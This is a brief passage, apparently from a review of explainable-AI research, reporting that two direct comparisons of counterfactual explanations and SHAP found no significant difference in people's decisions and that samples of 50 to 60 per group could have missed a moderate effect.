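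Neither of the two direct comparisons between counterfactuals and SHAP found a significant difference in how well people decided. With 50 to 60 people in each group, the studies were large enough to rule out a very large advantage for either kind of explanation, but they could have missed a moderate one.
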